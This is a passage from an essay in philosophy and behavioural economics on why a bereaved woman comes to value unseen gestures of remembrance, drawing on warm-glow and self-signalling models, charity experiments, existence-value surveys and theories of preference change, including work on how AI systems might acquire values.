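Perhaps it is a mistake to look for a reason at all. Many philosophers follow David Hume in believing that someone who acts intentionally wants something and believes her act is a way to get it. In 1991, Rosalind Hursthouse argued that many emotional acts don't fit this pattern. *Voodoo dolls and angry lions* (Scarantino and Nielsen, 2015) lists some of her examples, such as kicking a door in anger, covering one's face in the dark out of shame, and rolling around in a dead wife's clothes out of grief. Hursthouse says that such acts are usually intentional, but that the person doesn't believe they serve any further end and wouldn't do them if she weren't in the grip of the emotion. She calls them "arational", meaning that they aren't done for a reason but aren't irrational either.

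Michael Smith replied that the widower does have a suitable desire and belief. He wants to roll around in the clothes, and he believes he can do so by doing what he is doing. Smith admitted that this explains very little until we add that the man is grieving. Peter Goldie thought that some of these acts are connected with a wish. Jane scratches the eyes out of a photograph of Joan because she would like to scratch out Joan's eyes, but is too civilised to do more than imagine it. Scarantino and Nielsen similarly suggest that some arational acts are displaced, like the things animals do when something keeps them from a goal. We might say the same of Ben. He would like to do something for Ana's brother, but death prevents it, so he lights a candle instead.

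Hursthouse's account probably fits Ana's first weeks of mourning better than her habits at 45. More than twenty years after the funeral, she may be quite calm when she tidies a stranger's grave. Ben lights his candle because of the date, and he doesn't need to be in the grip of an emotion either.

Bennett's (2016) account in *Expressive Actions* suits deliberate acts like these. When his grandfather died, the funeral director asked whether Bennett and his brothers would carry the coffin. They decided to, and Bennett later wondered why. It was the custom, and they thought their mother would want them to do it, but that doesn't explain why she would want it. He doubts that they were mainly trying to relieve their feelings or tell the other mourners something. Bennett suggests that they wanted to do justice to their loss by giving outward form to what their grandfather had meant to them. That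 is a reason for carrying the coffin, even though doing so wasn't a means to anything else. Expressive acts seem to lack reasons only if we assume that every reason concerns a means to an end.

On this account, a gesture can also be inadequate. Rinsing a cup would be a poor way to mark a grandfather's death, however sad the person doing it. Bennett (2022), in *Could There Be Expressive Reasons?*, looks for the reasons behind acts such as thanking, congratulating and saluting. Those acts normally have a recipient who notices them, so the coffin is a better comparison for Ben's candle.

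### A warm glow, or evidence about oneself

Economists once assumed that donors to a charity care only about how much money it has. If so, and the government takes $10 from a donor in tax and passes it to her charity, she will give $10 less, since she has no reason to care who pays. In practice, donors' gifts seem to fall by much less than that. Andreoni showed in 1989 and 1990 how this could happen if people also get a "warm glow" from giving. The utility of a donor *i* is then

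*U*i = *u*(*x*i, *G*, *g*i),

where *x*i is what she spends on herself, *g*i is her own gift, and *G* is everything the charity receives, including her gift. A pure altruist cares only about *x*i and *G*. Someone who gives purely for the glow cares only about *x*i and *g*i, and would give just as much to a charity that already had all the money it could use. Andreoni called people who care about all three "impure altruists".

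The model concerns money, but we can apply the idea to Ana. On this account, she clears the grave to get the pleasant feeling of having done her bit. The formula doesn't commit us to this motive, though. Her own gift *g*i could enter her utility because she enjoys giving, but also because she thinks that giving is fitting or is a way of being for someone. Adams could therefore accept the formula. It becomes deflationary only when we add that the donor gives in order to have the feeling.

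Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec suggested a different benefit, which they called self-signalling. They assume that people can't tell by introspection how generous or loyal they are, so they learn about themselves partly from what they do (psychologists call this self-perception). A good deed then brings good news about the person who does it. In a simple version, she chooses the act *x* that maximises

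*V*(*x*) = *u*(*x*) + *λ* × E[*v*(*θ*) | *x*],

where *u*(*x*) is the value of the outcome, *θ* is her unknown character, *v*(*θ*) is how much she values having that character, and *λ* is how much she cares about the news. The second term is what she can expect her character to be worth to her, given what she has done.

Suppose Ana is 60% sure that she is someone who does not forget the dead. Such a person would clear the grave in a given spring with probability 0.9, and anyone else with probability 0.3. If Ana goes, her confidence rises to 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.12), or about 0.82. If she stays home, it falls to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.28), or about 0.18. If being such a person is worth 5 to her and *λ* is 1, the news from going is worth about 3.2 more than the news from staying home, which easily outweighs a sore back.

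However, Ana may discount the evidence her visit gives her. If she goes to the cemetery for the good news, someone who forgets the dead but likes to think well of herself might go too, which makes the visit weaker evidence. Bodner and Prelec consider both people who take their own acts at face value and people who discount them. In Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole's models, people remember what they did better than why they did it, so a good deed can reassure them once they have forgotten the motive.

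Adams comes close to this idea when he writes that someone who suppresses every outward sign of her opposition to a persecuting regime may begin to wonder whether she really opposes it. For Adams, though, expressing the opposition helps to make it real, whereas in models of self-signalling the expression is only evidence of it. To tell these two accounts apart, we could offer Ana equally good evidence from another source, such as a forgotten diary that proves her devotion to the dead. If she only wanted evidence, she could now stop raking.

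### Three changes to the gesture

Suppose Ana has taken a drug and will forget clearing the grave as soon as she finishes. On the warm-glow account, she has less reason to go, because she can still enjoy a glow while she rakes but won't look back on the visit with satisfaction. If self-signalling depends on memory, the visit is useless as a signal, because she won't have the evidence later. On Bodner and Prelec's version, she might still enjoy the good news for a few minutes. Forgetting doesn't change what the visit stands for or whether it does justice to the dead. If Ana would go just as willingly, this would be some evidence that she isn't going for the feeling or the news.

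Suppose that Ana has flu one spring and a neighbour clears the grave in her place. If Ana only wanted the grave to be tidy, she has missed nothing. But she gets no glow from tidying it and learns nothing about her own loyalty, except perhaps from having asked the neighbour to go. If she is disappointed, we can't conclude that she wanted the glow or the evidence, because the philosophers' accounts could also explain her disappointment. On those accounts, the neighbour's raking doesn't express Ana's feelings, and the neighbour, rather than Ana, has been for the dead that morning. Nozick and Adams leave some room for substitutes, since by convention one person can act on behalf of another, as when an ambassador lays a wreath for her country.

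In the remaining case, the gesture is Ben's and Ana never learns of it. Ben may well get a warm glow and some reassurance about his own loyalty from lighting his candle, but this can't explain why Ana cares. She doesn't light the candle, so she gets no such glow, and Ben's loyalty is no evidence of hers. Hursthouse and Bennett can explain why Ben lights the candle, but they also need to add something to explain Ana's interest in it. Adams can explain her interest, since he thinks we care who and what our friends are for. Ana may care whether Ben is still for her brother much as she cares whether Ben is honest, without wanting proof. Nozick's formula concerns a person's own choices, but the candle can stand for loyalty to Ana's brother whoever lights it, and Ana can value it for that.

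| Account | Ana will forget the gesture | Someone else makes it in her place | Ben makes it and she never learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic utility | Value unchanged | Depends on whether the substitute can represent her | Can explain her concern |
| Being for someone | Value unchanged | Mostly lost, unless she sent the substitute | Can explain her concern |
| Expressing or doing justice to a feeling | Value unchanged | Mostly lost | Explains Ben's act only |
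| Warm glow | Only the feeling of the moment remains | Lost | Explains Ben's act only |
| Self-signalling | Mostly or wholly lost | Lost | Explains Ben's act only |

Defenders of the deflationary accounts can reply that Ana does do something, since she cares about the candle and tells people so. Caring about an unseen candle requires no sacrifice and lets her feel like a devoted sister. This is hard to rule out when we have only her word. We would have better evidence if she made a sacrifice, as she does when she takes Ben's evening shift to make it more likely that he lights the candle. Even then, she might be taking the shift to feel devoted. Suppose she found out that the shift makes no difference to whether Ben lights his candle. She could go on taking it every year if she wanted to feel devoted, but she would stop if she wanted the candle lit.

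### Giving that makes no difference

Crumpler and Grossman, in *An Experimental Test of Warm Glow Giving*, ran a similar test with money. Each student chose a charity from a list of ten. The experimenter promised the charity $10 and gave the student another $10 to keep or donate. Every dollar the student donated reduced the experimenter's contribution by a dollar, so the charity received $10 whatever the student did. (In the last of the six sessions, both sums were $15.) The students used code numbers, so nobody could tell who had given what. A pure altruist has no reason to give anything here.

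Of the 102 students who clearly understood the rules, 57% gave something, and the average gift was about a fifth of the money. Some of these gifts may not have been entirely private, because students in the first two sessions could choose to have their names sent to the charity. In those sessions, 77% gave. In the later sessions, students first took a short quiz that made clear their gifts would change nothing, and 51% still gave. Crumpler and Grossman acknowledge that some students may have wanted to save the experimenter money, or to do what they thought was expected of them.

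These results count against the idea that people give only to increase what a charity receives. They don't favour the warm glow over symbolic value, however, because the design removes only the wish to help as a motive. A student can still be for Doctors Without Borders by giving to it, even if the charity ends up with no more money.

Crumpler and Grossman think that the warm glow is responsible for much of what people give. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2014), in *Why Do People Give?*, found it to be much weaker. They paired each participant with a child aged between 1 and 12 whose home had suffered serious fire damage. Donations went to the Red Cross to buy books for the child, and the experimenters were the only other donors. The experimenters measured how much participants reduced their gifts when money was taken from them and added to the experimenters' gift. Participants gave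 97 cents less for each dollar moved when the experimenters were giving little, and 82 cents less when the experimenters were giving a lot. A pure altruist would give a full dollar less in both cases. The experimenters estimated that the warm glow was on average less than a twentieth as strong as altruism, and that 9% of participants gave only for the glow.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues illustrate their model with the utility function

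*U* = (1 − *α* − *β*) ln *x* + *α* ln *G* + *β* ln *g*,

where *α* is the strength of altruism and *β* the strength of the warm glow. They use *α* = 0.40 and *β* = 0.10 as an example. Someone with these preferences and $10 to spend would give half of it if she were the only donor. In Crumpler and Grossman's experiment, *G* stays the same whatever she does, so she chooses *g* to maximise 0.5 ln(10 − *g*) + 0.1 ln *g*. She then gives 10 × *β* / (1 − *α*), or about $1.67. Her gift is still a third of what it was, although her altruism is four times as strong as her warm glow.

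We therefore can't infer how strong the glow is by comparing the 20% that Crumpler and Grossman's students gave with the 30% to 50% that people give in ordinary charity experiments. But if *β* were only a twentieth of *α*, she would give about 3%, so the experiments' results still conflict to some extent. The function also can't be right for everybody, because it implies that everyone gives something. Perhaps people think harder about results when they can help a particular child than when reading a list of charities.

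The recipient also matters. In 1994, Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues let students divide $10 with an unknown fellow student, using a double-blind procedure that hid each choice even from the experimenters. About two-thirds gave nothing. When Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman made the Red Cross the recipient, people gave an average of 30%, as Crumpler and Grossman report. A glow that came simply from handing over money shouldn't depend on who received it. If it does depend on the cause, it probably comes from already caring about that cause.

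In *Pay-What-You-Want, Identity and Self-Signaling in Markets*, Gneezy, Gneezy and colleagues (2012) looked for self-signalling outside the laboratory. At a buffet restaurant in Vienna where guests pay what they like for the food, 257 customers paid either at the counter, where staff saw the amount, or in an envelope dropped into a box. Some first read that the average payment on an earlier day had been €6, and anonymity made no difference to what they paid. The others paid an average of €4.66 at the counter and €0.71 more when nobody could see. Gneezy and colleagues suggest that customers at the counter could attribute their payment to being watched, so they learned less about themselves from paying well.

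The researchers claim only that being observed sometimes reduces what people pay, and the effect was smaller once they allowed for customers' ages. Only the customers who paid anonymously received €20 in change, so that they could pay the exact amount they wanted. Being trusted with the money might have made them more generous.

Two other experiments by Gneezy and colleagues suggest that some people would rather buy nothing than feel stingy. At an amusement park, 8.39% of riders bought a photo of themselves when they could name the price, and they paid $0.92 on average. When half of the money went to charity, buyers paid an average of $5.33, but only 4.49% of riders bought a photo. It made no significant difference whether the people queuing behind could see the amount. On sightseeing boats, 64% of passengers bought a photo for $5, but only 55% did when they could choose the price, even though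 they could have chosen $5. The simplest explanation is that people didn't like to think of themselves as paying too little, though some may have been embarrassed in front of the cashier.

Gneezy and colleagues also cite an experiment by Jason Dana and colleagues, in which some people preferred to take $9 and leave rather than have $10 to divide with a stranger. But almost nobody gave up the dollar to leave when the stranger would never learn about the money. This suggests people worried more about what the stranger might think than about what their choice showed them about themselves.

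### Paying for nature one will never see

The people in these experiments decided what they themselves would do, so we can't learn much from the results about how someone could value Ben's candle. Environmental economists have studied a closer parallel. In 1967, John Krutilla pointed out that many people value wilderness they will never visit. Economists now call this existence value. Krutilla wrote that some of these people get satisfaction from knowing that parts of North America are still wild, but would be appalled to find themselves there. His description is open to a deflationary reading, because a person who wrongly believed that the wilderness had survived would have the same satisfaction. Ana is more like someone who wants the wilderness to survive even if she never hears of it again.

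Existence value became a legal question after March 1989, when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil into Prince William Sound. The state of Alaska wanted to put a dollar value on the loss to Americans in general, most of whom would never go there. Working for the state, Richard Carson, Robert Mitchell and colleagues interviewed 1,043 people across the country. The interviewers described a plan to use escort ships to prevent a similar spill over the next ten years. They asked each person whether they would vote for the plan if it cost their household a certain amount in a one-off tax. About two-thirds said yes to $10, and about a third to $120. The researchers estimated that the median household would pay about $31, which comes to $2.8 billion for the whole country.

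Exxon paid for research by critics of such surveys. In one of these studies, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to cover oil ponds in which migrating birds were dying. They told one group that this would save 2,000 birds, a second 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. That is 4 cents per bird in the first group and less than a twentieth of a cent in the third.

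Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch argued in 1992 that people who say what they would pay for a public good are buying "moral satisfaction", the feeling of contributing to a good cause. In a telephone survey in Vancouver, they asked some residents what they would pay for a broad package of environmental services, which included preparing for disasters. The median answer was $50. They asked others only about equipment and trained staff for rescue work, a small part of the package, and the median answer was $25. But when the first group divided up their money, the median amount for rescue work was $1. Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that a small cause can provide moral satisfaction almost as well as a large one.

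Defenders of the surveys, including Carson and Michael Hanemann, blamed poor questions. Desvousges and colleagues had given shoppers a questionnaire that described the birds at risk as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population. Those percentages may have seemed much the same to someone who had never thought about oil ponds and had to come up with a figure on the spot. Carson later reviewed studies that asked separate groups about different quantities, and found that in most of them people would pay more for larger quantities. A panel of experts advising the US government, led by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, concluded in 1993 that careful surveys could give courts a reasonable starting point. The panel wanted researchers to check that the answers varied with quantity. Critics can still say that paying a little more for a hundred times as many birds isn't enough.

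We should also expect insensitivity to quantity if the answers are symbolic. A person who offers $80 may be taking a stand for wild birds, and she doesn't take a stand a hundred times as big when there are a hundred times as many birds. So even if the bird study was sound, it gives us little reason to prefer the moral satisfaction explanation to Adams's. The insensitivity is still a problem for anyone who says she cares about the birds themselves, because every dead bird is a further loss.

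Ana has no such problem. She wouldn't value ten candles ten times as much as one, and might find ten a little theatrical, but it would be odd to conclude that she doesn't care about the one. We could learn more by changing something that ought to matter to her. Suppose one year Ben lights a candle on the anniversary only because of a power cut, and doesn't think of her brother. If Ana thought this was just as good, we would have reason to doubt that she cares about remembrance.

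## How valuing comes to reach unseen things

Adams can explain why Ana at 45 cares whether Ben is still for her brother. But his explanation would have been just as good when she was 25 and said she didn't care, so it can't account for the change. Philosophers and psychologists have described several processes that could extend a person's concern beyond what she sees, and some recent proposals come from researchers who study human motives to think about AI. More than one of these processes may have affected Ana. She may have changed without trying to, though people sometimes do try to acquire a value. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this aspiration.

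### Means that become ends

In chapter 4 of *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill asks why people love money. Coins have no more natural appeal than shiny pebbles, and at first people want them only for what they will buy. But having money so regularly leads to getting other things that people come to enjoy simply having it. Some end up keener to own money than to spend it, and want more of it even as they lose interest in the things it buys. Mill thought people come to love power, fame and virtue in the same way. A child behaves well to earn rewards and avoid trouble, and if all goes well she grows into an adult who wants to be good whatever she gets for it.

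Ana may have benefited when friends remembered her brother. At 25, she found that the friends who thought of him were the ones who phoned, wrote or visited, so she had reason to hope that they would think of him. After years of such comfort, the thought that somebody remembers him could have come to please her whether or not anyone got in touch.

But unlike the miser, who handles his coins every day, Ana has had no news of a candle since the funeral. None of Ben's private candles has been followed by a visit she could connect with it. If Mill's explanation fits her, something broader must have become an end, such as people remembering her brother, and the candle matters to her as a case of it. Mill doesn't explain how broad the new end will be.

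Mill also says that people who want virtue for its own sake want it because it pleases them to be conscious of having it, or pains them to be conscious of lacking it. Ana would reject this account, because a false belief that Ben lights the candle would give her the same pleasure, and she says she would not settle for that. We can accept Mill's account of how a means becomes an end without accepting that the person then wants it for the pleasure. The new end also may not be worth having, as with the miser, or with what C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture, in which a simple score replaces the richer thing it measures.

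In 1937 the American psychologist Gordon Allport made the more general claim that an adult's motive can grow out of an earlier one and then continue without it. He called this "functional autonomy", and compared a motive to a tree, which grew from a seed but no longer feeds on it. A former sailor who has made money in the city still longs for the sea, although he no longer earns his living from it. A craftsman takes pains over a job even when careless work would sell just as well. Allport was arguing against psychologists such as Freud, who traced adult motives to a few early drives.

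Allport later distinguished routines that continue out of habit from interests and values that a person regards as her own. Ana's visits to the neighbouring grave could be either. She might have tidied it one spring after finishing her brother's, and done the same each year since. We could find out more if she moved to another city. A mere routine would probably lapse, but if she valued the grave's upkeep for its own sake, she might ask a friend who still lived nearby to clear the leaves.

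Functional autonomy describes what happens better than it explains it. A response learned through reward usually weakens when the reward stops. A dog that comes running at the sound of a tin will eventually stop coming if the tin is always empty. By the same reasoning, Ana's interest in remembrance should have faded in the cases where she hears nothing. A sceptic can say that there must still be some hidden reward, and that the sailor, for instance, really misses being young. If we don't accept this about Ana, we need to explain why her interest hasn't faded and how it came to cover candles she has never heard about.

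### One principle for many cases

Her interest may have spread because she came to see the things she already valued as special cases of something simpler and broader. Ngo (2023) describes this process in *Value systematization*. He is mainly concerned with what AI systems might come to value, but he begins with people and an analogy from science. Physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity, and biologists came to explain many facts about animal behaviour with the theory of evolution. Scientists who do this want a theory that is simple but also fits the data. According to Ngo, someone who systematises her values similarly trades off simplicity against "conservatism", by which he means keeping the values and goals she already has.

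Ngo's clearest example is utilitarianism, which replaces many separate moral convictions with a concern for welfare. It is very simple, but adopting it means giving up a good deal that most people believe, so it attracts people who care much more about simplicity than about keeping their existing beliefs. A person gives up less if she starts with concern for herself and those around her and extends it to a wider circle, or if she becomes an environmentalist after caring about many separate harms to nature. Ngo notes that people systematise their moral preferences far more than their other preferences, such as their tastes in food.

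At 25, Ana valued the friends at the funeral, the letters and the soup. "I care about kindnesses that I get to hear of" covers all of them. So does "I care about kindness to me and my brother", which is shorter because it leaves out the condition about hearing. The two principles differ only over kindnesses she never hears of, and she knew of no such cases. If she came to prefer the shorter principle, she would find that it also covered Ben's candle. She would have to take back a remark she once made about unseen kindness, but not give up anything she had enjoyed or worked for.

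Simplicity could also have led Ana to adopt the principle "I care about feeling looked after", which is at least as short and covers the same funeral, letters and soup. She would then have cared even less about unseen things at 45 than she did at 25. Conservatism counts against this principle, because at 25 she would probably have been upset to learn that someone had forged the letters, however much they comforted her. So this explanation works only if Ana already cared about more than her feelings. It explains how concern spreads from seen kindnesses to unseen ones better than it explains how anyone comes to care about real kindnesses.

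The broader principle can also vary in scope. If Ana's principle were "I want people to remember my brother", it would not cover the soup, which the neighbour brought for her. The wider principle "the dead should have someone who remembers them" would cover the stranger's grave, and her habit of clearing that grave is some evidence that she holds it.

Values can also become narrower, which Ngo calls "value concretization". Someone who once cared about friendship in general may come to care mostly about particular friends. Perhaps Ana began by wanting people to remember her brother in some way and now wants Ben to light this particular candle. We could ask whether she would be equally content if Ben planted a tree instead. Ngo doubts that we can always sort a person's motives into ends and means, and someone in Ana's position might not know whether she wants the candle itself or only wants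 her brother to be remembered.

Peter Singer gave reasoning an even larger role in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He argued that altruism first evolved among relatives and among neighbours who could return a favour. But people who live together have to defend their conduct to one another, and "because it suits me" won't persuade anyone else, so they start to give reasons that don't depend on who is speaking. Once they reason this way, they have no good ground for limiting their concern to their own family or tribe. Singer compared reasoning to an escalator that can carry us further than we meant to go.

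Singer wrote about whose interests count, and Ana's change concerns which facts count, but she could have reasoned in a similar way. When she first cleared the stranger's grave, she must have thought it worth doing even though nobody would hear of it. She could hardly think this about her own act and also think that Ben's candle made no difference because *she* would not hear of it.

An argument like that may persuade Ana that she ought to care about the candle and still leave her unmoved, as many people are by causes they sincerely call important. To explain why she does care, we also need to say something about feeling.

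### Compassion for people who are absent

Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, proposes a hypothesis about how feelings reach things that nobody will observe. He imagines that an all-powerful being, Omega, offers him a button. If he presses it, a speck of dust will irritate the eye of an alien too far away for news of it ever to arrive, and 100,000 people will escape HIV. He presses it. Omega returns every day with a worse offer. By the tenth day, the button would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for his spouse. Nobody would ever know, but of course he refuses.

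His refusal is puzzling if people learn what to want from what brings pleasure and pain. The early presses went well and did him no harm, so we might expect him to learn, as the dog learns about the tin, that hurting distant aliens is a good policy. Byrnes replies that when he thinks about the aliens suffering, he feels a displeasure "every bit as real and immediate as stubbing my toe". We still need to explain why the thought hurts him when he has never seen, heard or touched an alien.

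He proposes that the brainstem contains inborn detectors that respond to faces, voices and some kinds of touch, and so register when a person is nearby. A second system learns to predict when these detectors will respond, using anything going on in the observer's own mind, including her thoughts. Once trained, it can set off the same reaction when she only thinks of someone. In his hypothesis, the second system learns only while the senses are detecting a person. When nobody is there, it keeps responding to thoughts but stops correcting its predictions. On this account, being alone does not make people unlearn the compassion they learned around others.

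We can put this in a simplified formula. Let *w* be how strongly the thought of an absent person sets off the reaction. Let *r* be 1 if the senses detect a person and 0 if they don't, and let *η* be the learning rate. After each occasion,

*w*new = *w*old + *η*(*r* − *w*old).

Suppose *w* starts at 1 and Ana thinks of her brother twenty times while alone, so *r* = 0 each time. If she kept learning at a rate of 0.2, each occasion would reduce *w* by a fifth, and it would end at about 0.01. She would have learned that thoughts of her brother don't mean anybody is there, and she would feel almost nothing when she had them. If her learning rate is 0 whenever she is alone, *w* stays at 1.

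This would explain why Ana's concern has not faded. She learned to feel for her brother and for Ben when they were in the room with her. It now hurts her to imagine the anniversary passing without anyone thinking of her brother, and she has no later experience that teaches her not to react this way. The hypothesis describes what causes her to care and doesn't imply that her own feelings are what she cares about.

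The hypothesis is less good at explaining when Ana changed. At 25 she had the same brainstem, and had spent far more time with her brother than with most of the people she has met since. Perhaps she had never really pictured someone remembering him in private, or perhaps the visitors and letters took up all her attention, but neither suggestion comes from the hypothesis.

Byrnes calls his account "still oversimplified", and he offers no experiment to support it. He also thinks the same kind of mechanism can keep a phobia going. If the idea of a spider alarms someone, her own alarm can seem to confirm that spiders are alarming, and thousands of harmless spiders may fail to correct that impression. So if Ana's concern has lasted for this reason, its persistence isn't evidence that it is wise.

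A commenter on Byrnes's post argues that a good deal of morality comes from culture and reasoning rather than from inborn social feelings. The commenter says that very few people before the 18th century had anything like the utilitarian's concern for all who can suffer, and that some people now feel it viscerally because they have lived with the idea for long enough. If this is right, someone who accepts Singer's argument and feels nothing may come to feel it later. Culture would also explain part of Ana's case. Inborn detectors for faces and voices might explain why she minds the thought that people have forgotten her brother, but not why a candle should count as remembering him, which she had to learn from other people.

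### Approval in the imagination

In two posts from November 2025, Byrnes separated sympathy from a drive he calls "Approval Reward". According to *Social drives 2*, a person doesn't need an audience to feel approved of. She can imagine how someone else would see her and feel proud of that. Ana, alone at the cemetery, might think how her brother would have smiled to see her there.

Psychologists have made a similar proposal about pride. Daniel Sznycer, lead author of a 2018 study, described it as an internal reward that draws people towards acts others would value, in comments Estrada reported for the University of California, Santa Barbara. His co-author Leda Cosmides added that this would not work well if people only found out afterwards which acts won approval. They need to anticipate approval, and a feeling based on that anticipation can arise when no approval is coming.

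Adam Smith noticed in the 18th century that people want to deserve praise as well as receive it. Someone who wanted only the praise would clear the grave when other people were in the cemetery and walk past it when nobody was. If imagining her brother's approval has led Ana to want to deserve it, she has a reason to clear the grave even when the cemetery is empty.

Approval probably can't fully explain even the tending of the grave. In a discussion beneath *Social drives 2*, a reader objects that approval can keep a practice going but that something else must have started it. The reply proposes two steps, in which social patterns first arise from nonsocial causes. Somebody had to begin tending graves before anyone could feel proud of it. Approval also does little to explain Ana's interest in the candle, since Ben's brother-in-arms loyalty earns her no credit, real or imagined, beyond what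 she might give herself for caring.

Byrnes's views on this are still changing. In June 2026, he added a note to *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, an older post on related questions, saying that hardly any of it was still worth reading and referring readers to the two newer posts.

### A fixed weighing and a new reason

We can describe the form of Ana's change without deciding which of these processes produced it. Economists usually assume that a person's fundamental preferences never change, and that when she seems to want something new she has merely learned something. Dietrich and List object in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (2009) that experience can change people in other ways. They develop the idea further in *Where do preferences come from?* (2010). One of their examples is a man who used to choose food for its rich taste. After an attack of gallstones, he chooses it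 for his health and no longer cares how rich it is.

The model has two parts. The person's *motivational state*, *M*, is the set of properties that currently move her when she compares alternatives. Her *weighing relation*, written ≥, ranks combinations of properties. She likes alternative *x* at least as much as *y* in state *M*, written *x* ≿*M* *y*, under the following condition:

*x* ≿*M* *y* if and only if {*p* in *M* : *x* has *p*} ≥ {*p* in *M* : *y* has *p*}.

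To compare two alternatives, we list the properties of each, cross out those that don't currently move her, and see which of the remaining lists she ranks higher. The weighing stays the same, but her preferences change when a property enters or leaves *M*.

Suppose Ben has a free half-hour on the anniversary. He could write Ana a cheerful card that doesn't mention her brother, for which she would thank him, or he could light the candle. Call the property of earning thanks *T* and the property of honouring the dead *H*. The card has *T* but not *H*, and the candle has *H* but not *T*. With more time, he could do both. Let Ana's weighing, at every age, be

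{*T*, *H*} > {*H*} > {*T*} > ∅,

where ∅ is the empty list. At 25, only *T* moves her, so *M* = {*T*}. At 45, honouring the dead moves her as well, so *M* = {*T*, *H*}.

| What Ben does | What counts for Ana at 25 | Her ranking | What counts for Ana at 45 | Her ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card and candle | {*T*} | Joint first | {*T*, *H*} | First |
| Candle only | ∅ | Joint last | {*H*} | Second |
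| Card only | {*T*} | Joint first | {*T*} | Third |
| Neither | ∅ | Joint last | ∅ | Last |

At 25, she prefers the card to the candle, because {*T*} ranks above ∅. She is indifferent between the candle and nothing, which is roughly what she said about unseen kindness. At 45, she prefers the candle to the card, because {*H*} ranks above {*T*}. She hasn't learned anything new about candles. She already knew at 25 that lighting one honours the dead, since she had watched Ben do it at the funeral, but this didn't move her.

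Dietrich and List leave psychologists to explain why a property starts to move someone. It might catch her attention or stir her emotions, or she might come to understand it better. All the processes we have considered could therefore bring *H* into Ana's motivational state. Properties may also crowd one another out. Dietrich and List mention Richard Titmuss, who compared voluntary blood donation in Britain with paid donation in the United States and suggested that attention to money can make people lose sight of the good they are doing. In the months after the funeral, Ana had dozens of people to thank, and thanks may have crowded out everything else.

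Dietrich and List's account rules out some patterns of preference, though they discuss the objection that it risks being unfalsifiable because we could explain any change by choosing a convenient set of properties. The account rests on two axioms. First, a person must be indifferent between alternatives that share all the properties that move her. Second, if a new property starts to move her but neither alternative has it, her preference between them must stay the same. Suppose Ana begins to care about whether Ben sings a hymn, which he does with neither the card nor the candle. If she then switched back to preferring the card, with nothing else in her motivational state having changed, the model would be wrong about her.

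### Is the change fundamental?

Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), argue that the model doesn't describe fundamental change. They reason that Ana's preference for the candle over the card isn't fundamental, because it follows from her weighing relation and her motivational state. The weighing relation looks very much like a preference, since it ranks combinations of properties, and Dietrich and List eventually called it one. The weighing relation is then her only fundamental preference here, and it hasn't changed in twenty years.

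If we accept this, Ana has always preferred honour for the dead to thanks, and only her attention or her feelings have changed. But it is not clear that the younger Ana had any such preference. According to Dietrich and List, a person's preferences fix how she weighs combinations of properties only if she could be in a motivational state that brings them into comparison. Ana can compare {*H*} with {*T*} only when both properties move her. If her grief made that impossible at 25, a young woman who ranked {*T*} above {*H*} would have had the same preferences as Ana in every state she could be in, so Ana's preferences would not determine which she ranked higher. The claim that her weighing never changed has content only if she could already have been moved by both, say on a day when she was less preoccupied.

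A fixed weighing also can't produce some changes. Suppose that at 25 Ana had found candles for the dead mawkish, so that she ranked {*H*} below ∅. If *H* had started to move her, she would have preferred Ben to light nothing. As long as only these two properties could move her, no shift in her attention could have made her prefer the candle to doing nothing. Strohmaier and Messerli give a similar example about a student who dislikes mathematics. They can find no rule of rationality that forbids her to change her weighing, and they doubt that a psychological law prevents it. Some people do come to love what they once found mawkish, and the model needs an addition to cover them.

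Strohmaier and Messerli propose a theory of why the same experience changes one person but not another. In their example, Doyle and Paris both prefer medicine to physics by the same margin and enrol as medical students. Each then experiences the death of a patient. They already knew that patients die, so they learn nothing relevant from it, but Doyle switches to physics and Paris stays. On this theory, Paris was more *committed* to her preference, meaning that it would have taken a more intense experience to overturn it. Commitment is separate from how much she prefers one option to the other. It might help to explain why Ana changed when she did. If she was strongly committed at 25 to caring only about what reached her, an ordinary anniversary would not have changed her, though a second bereavement might have.

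A more radical answer is that people have no fixed weighing to preserve or change. According to *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), a person constructs a preference when she needs it, by completing a pattern from her memories, her social surroundings and her sense of who she is. The theory's proponents claim that it can explain why people follow norms even when nothing material depends on it. Ana at 45 remembers twenty more anniversaries than she did at 25 and thinks of herself as someone who looks after graves, so she completes the pattern differently. The theory fits her story, but it would have fitted equally well if she had stopped caring about remembrance. Until its proponents specify which memories should have which effects, it gives us little reason to deny that she had stable preferences at either age.

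### Old values in the way a person divides her options

All these accounts treat values as something a person applies to options already in front of her. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that some of our values lie in how we divide up the options. Her example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and was sincerely committed to the religious law. Masha is now an atheist, and her feelings, choices and statements are all secular. Yet when she thinks about lunch, she still asks whether to have meat or dairy. She sets Shabbat apart from the rest of the week and counts her days from sunset. If she had instead asked whether she wanted something spicy, she might have eaten a different lunch.

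Aronowitz claims that Masha is ambivalent, and still partly values what she has disavowed. The natural reply is that her old questions are only a trace of values she used to have. To answer it, Aronowitz considers an artificial agent that has to get through a hedge maze. Its designer can choose the best way for it to represent the maze by working out

VOR(*c*) = U(*π*c) − C(*c*),

where VOR(*c*) is the value of a representation *c*, U(*π*c) is how well the agent does with the best plan it can make using *c*, and C(*c*) is the cost of thinking in that way. An agent that walks through the maze needs a floor plan, and one that trims the hedges needs to know their height. In these cases the division does merely reflect the agent's goals, because the designer derived it from them.

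People also acquire their ways of dividing up events from language, upbringing and old commitments. Aronowitz cites an experiment by Gerwien and von Stutterheim in which French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers tended to mark a new event when someone changed direction, and German speakers didn't, which matches a difference in how the two languages use verbs of motion. Since we can't derive these divisions from what people now want, Aronowitz concludes that they are part of what it is for people to value things.

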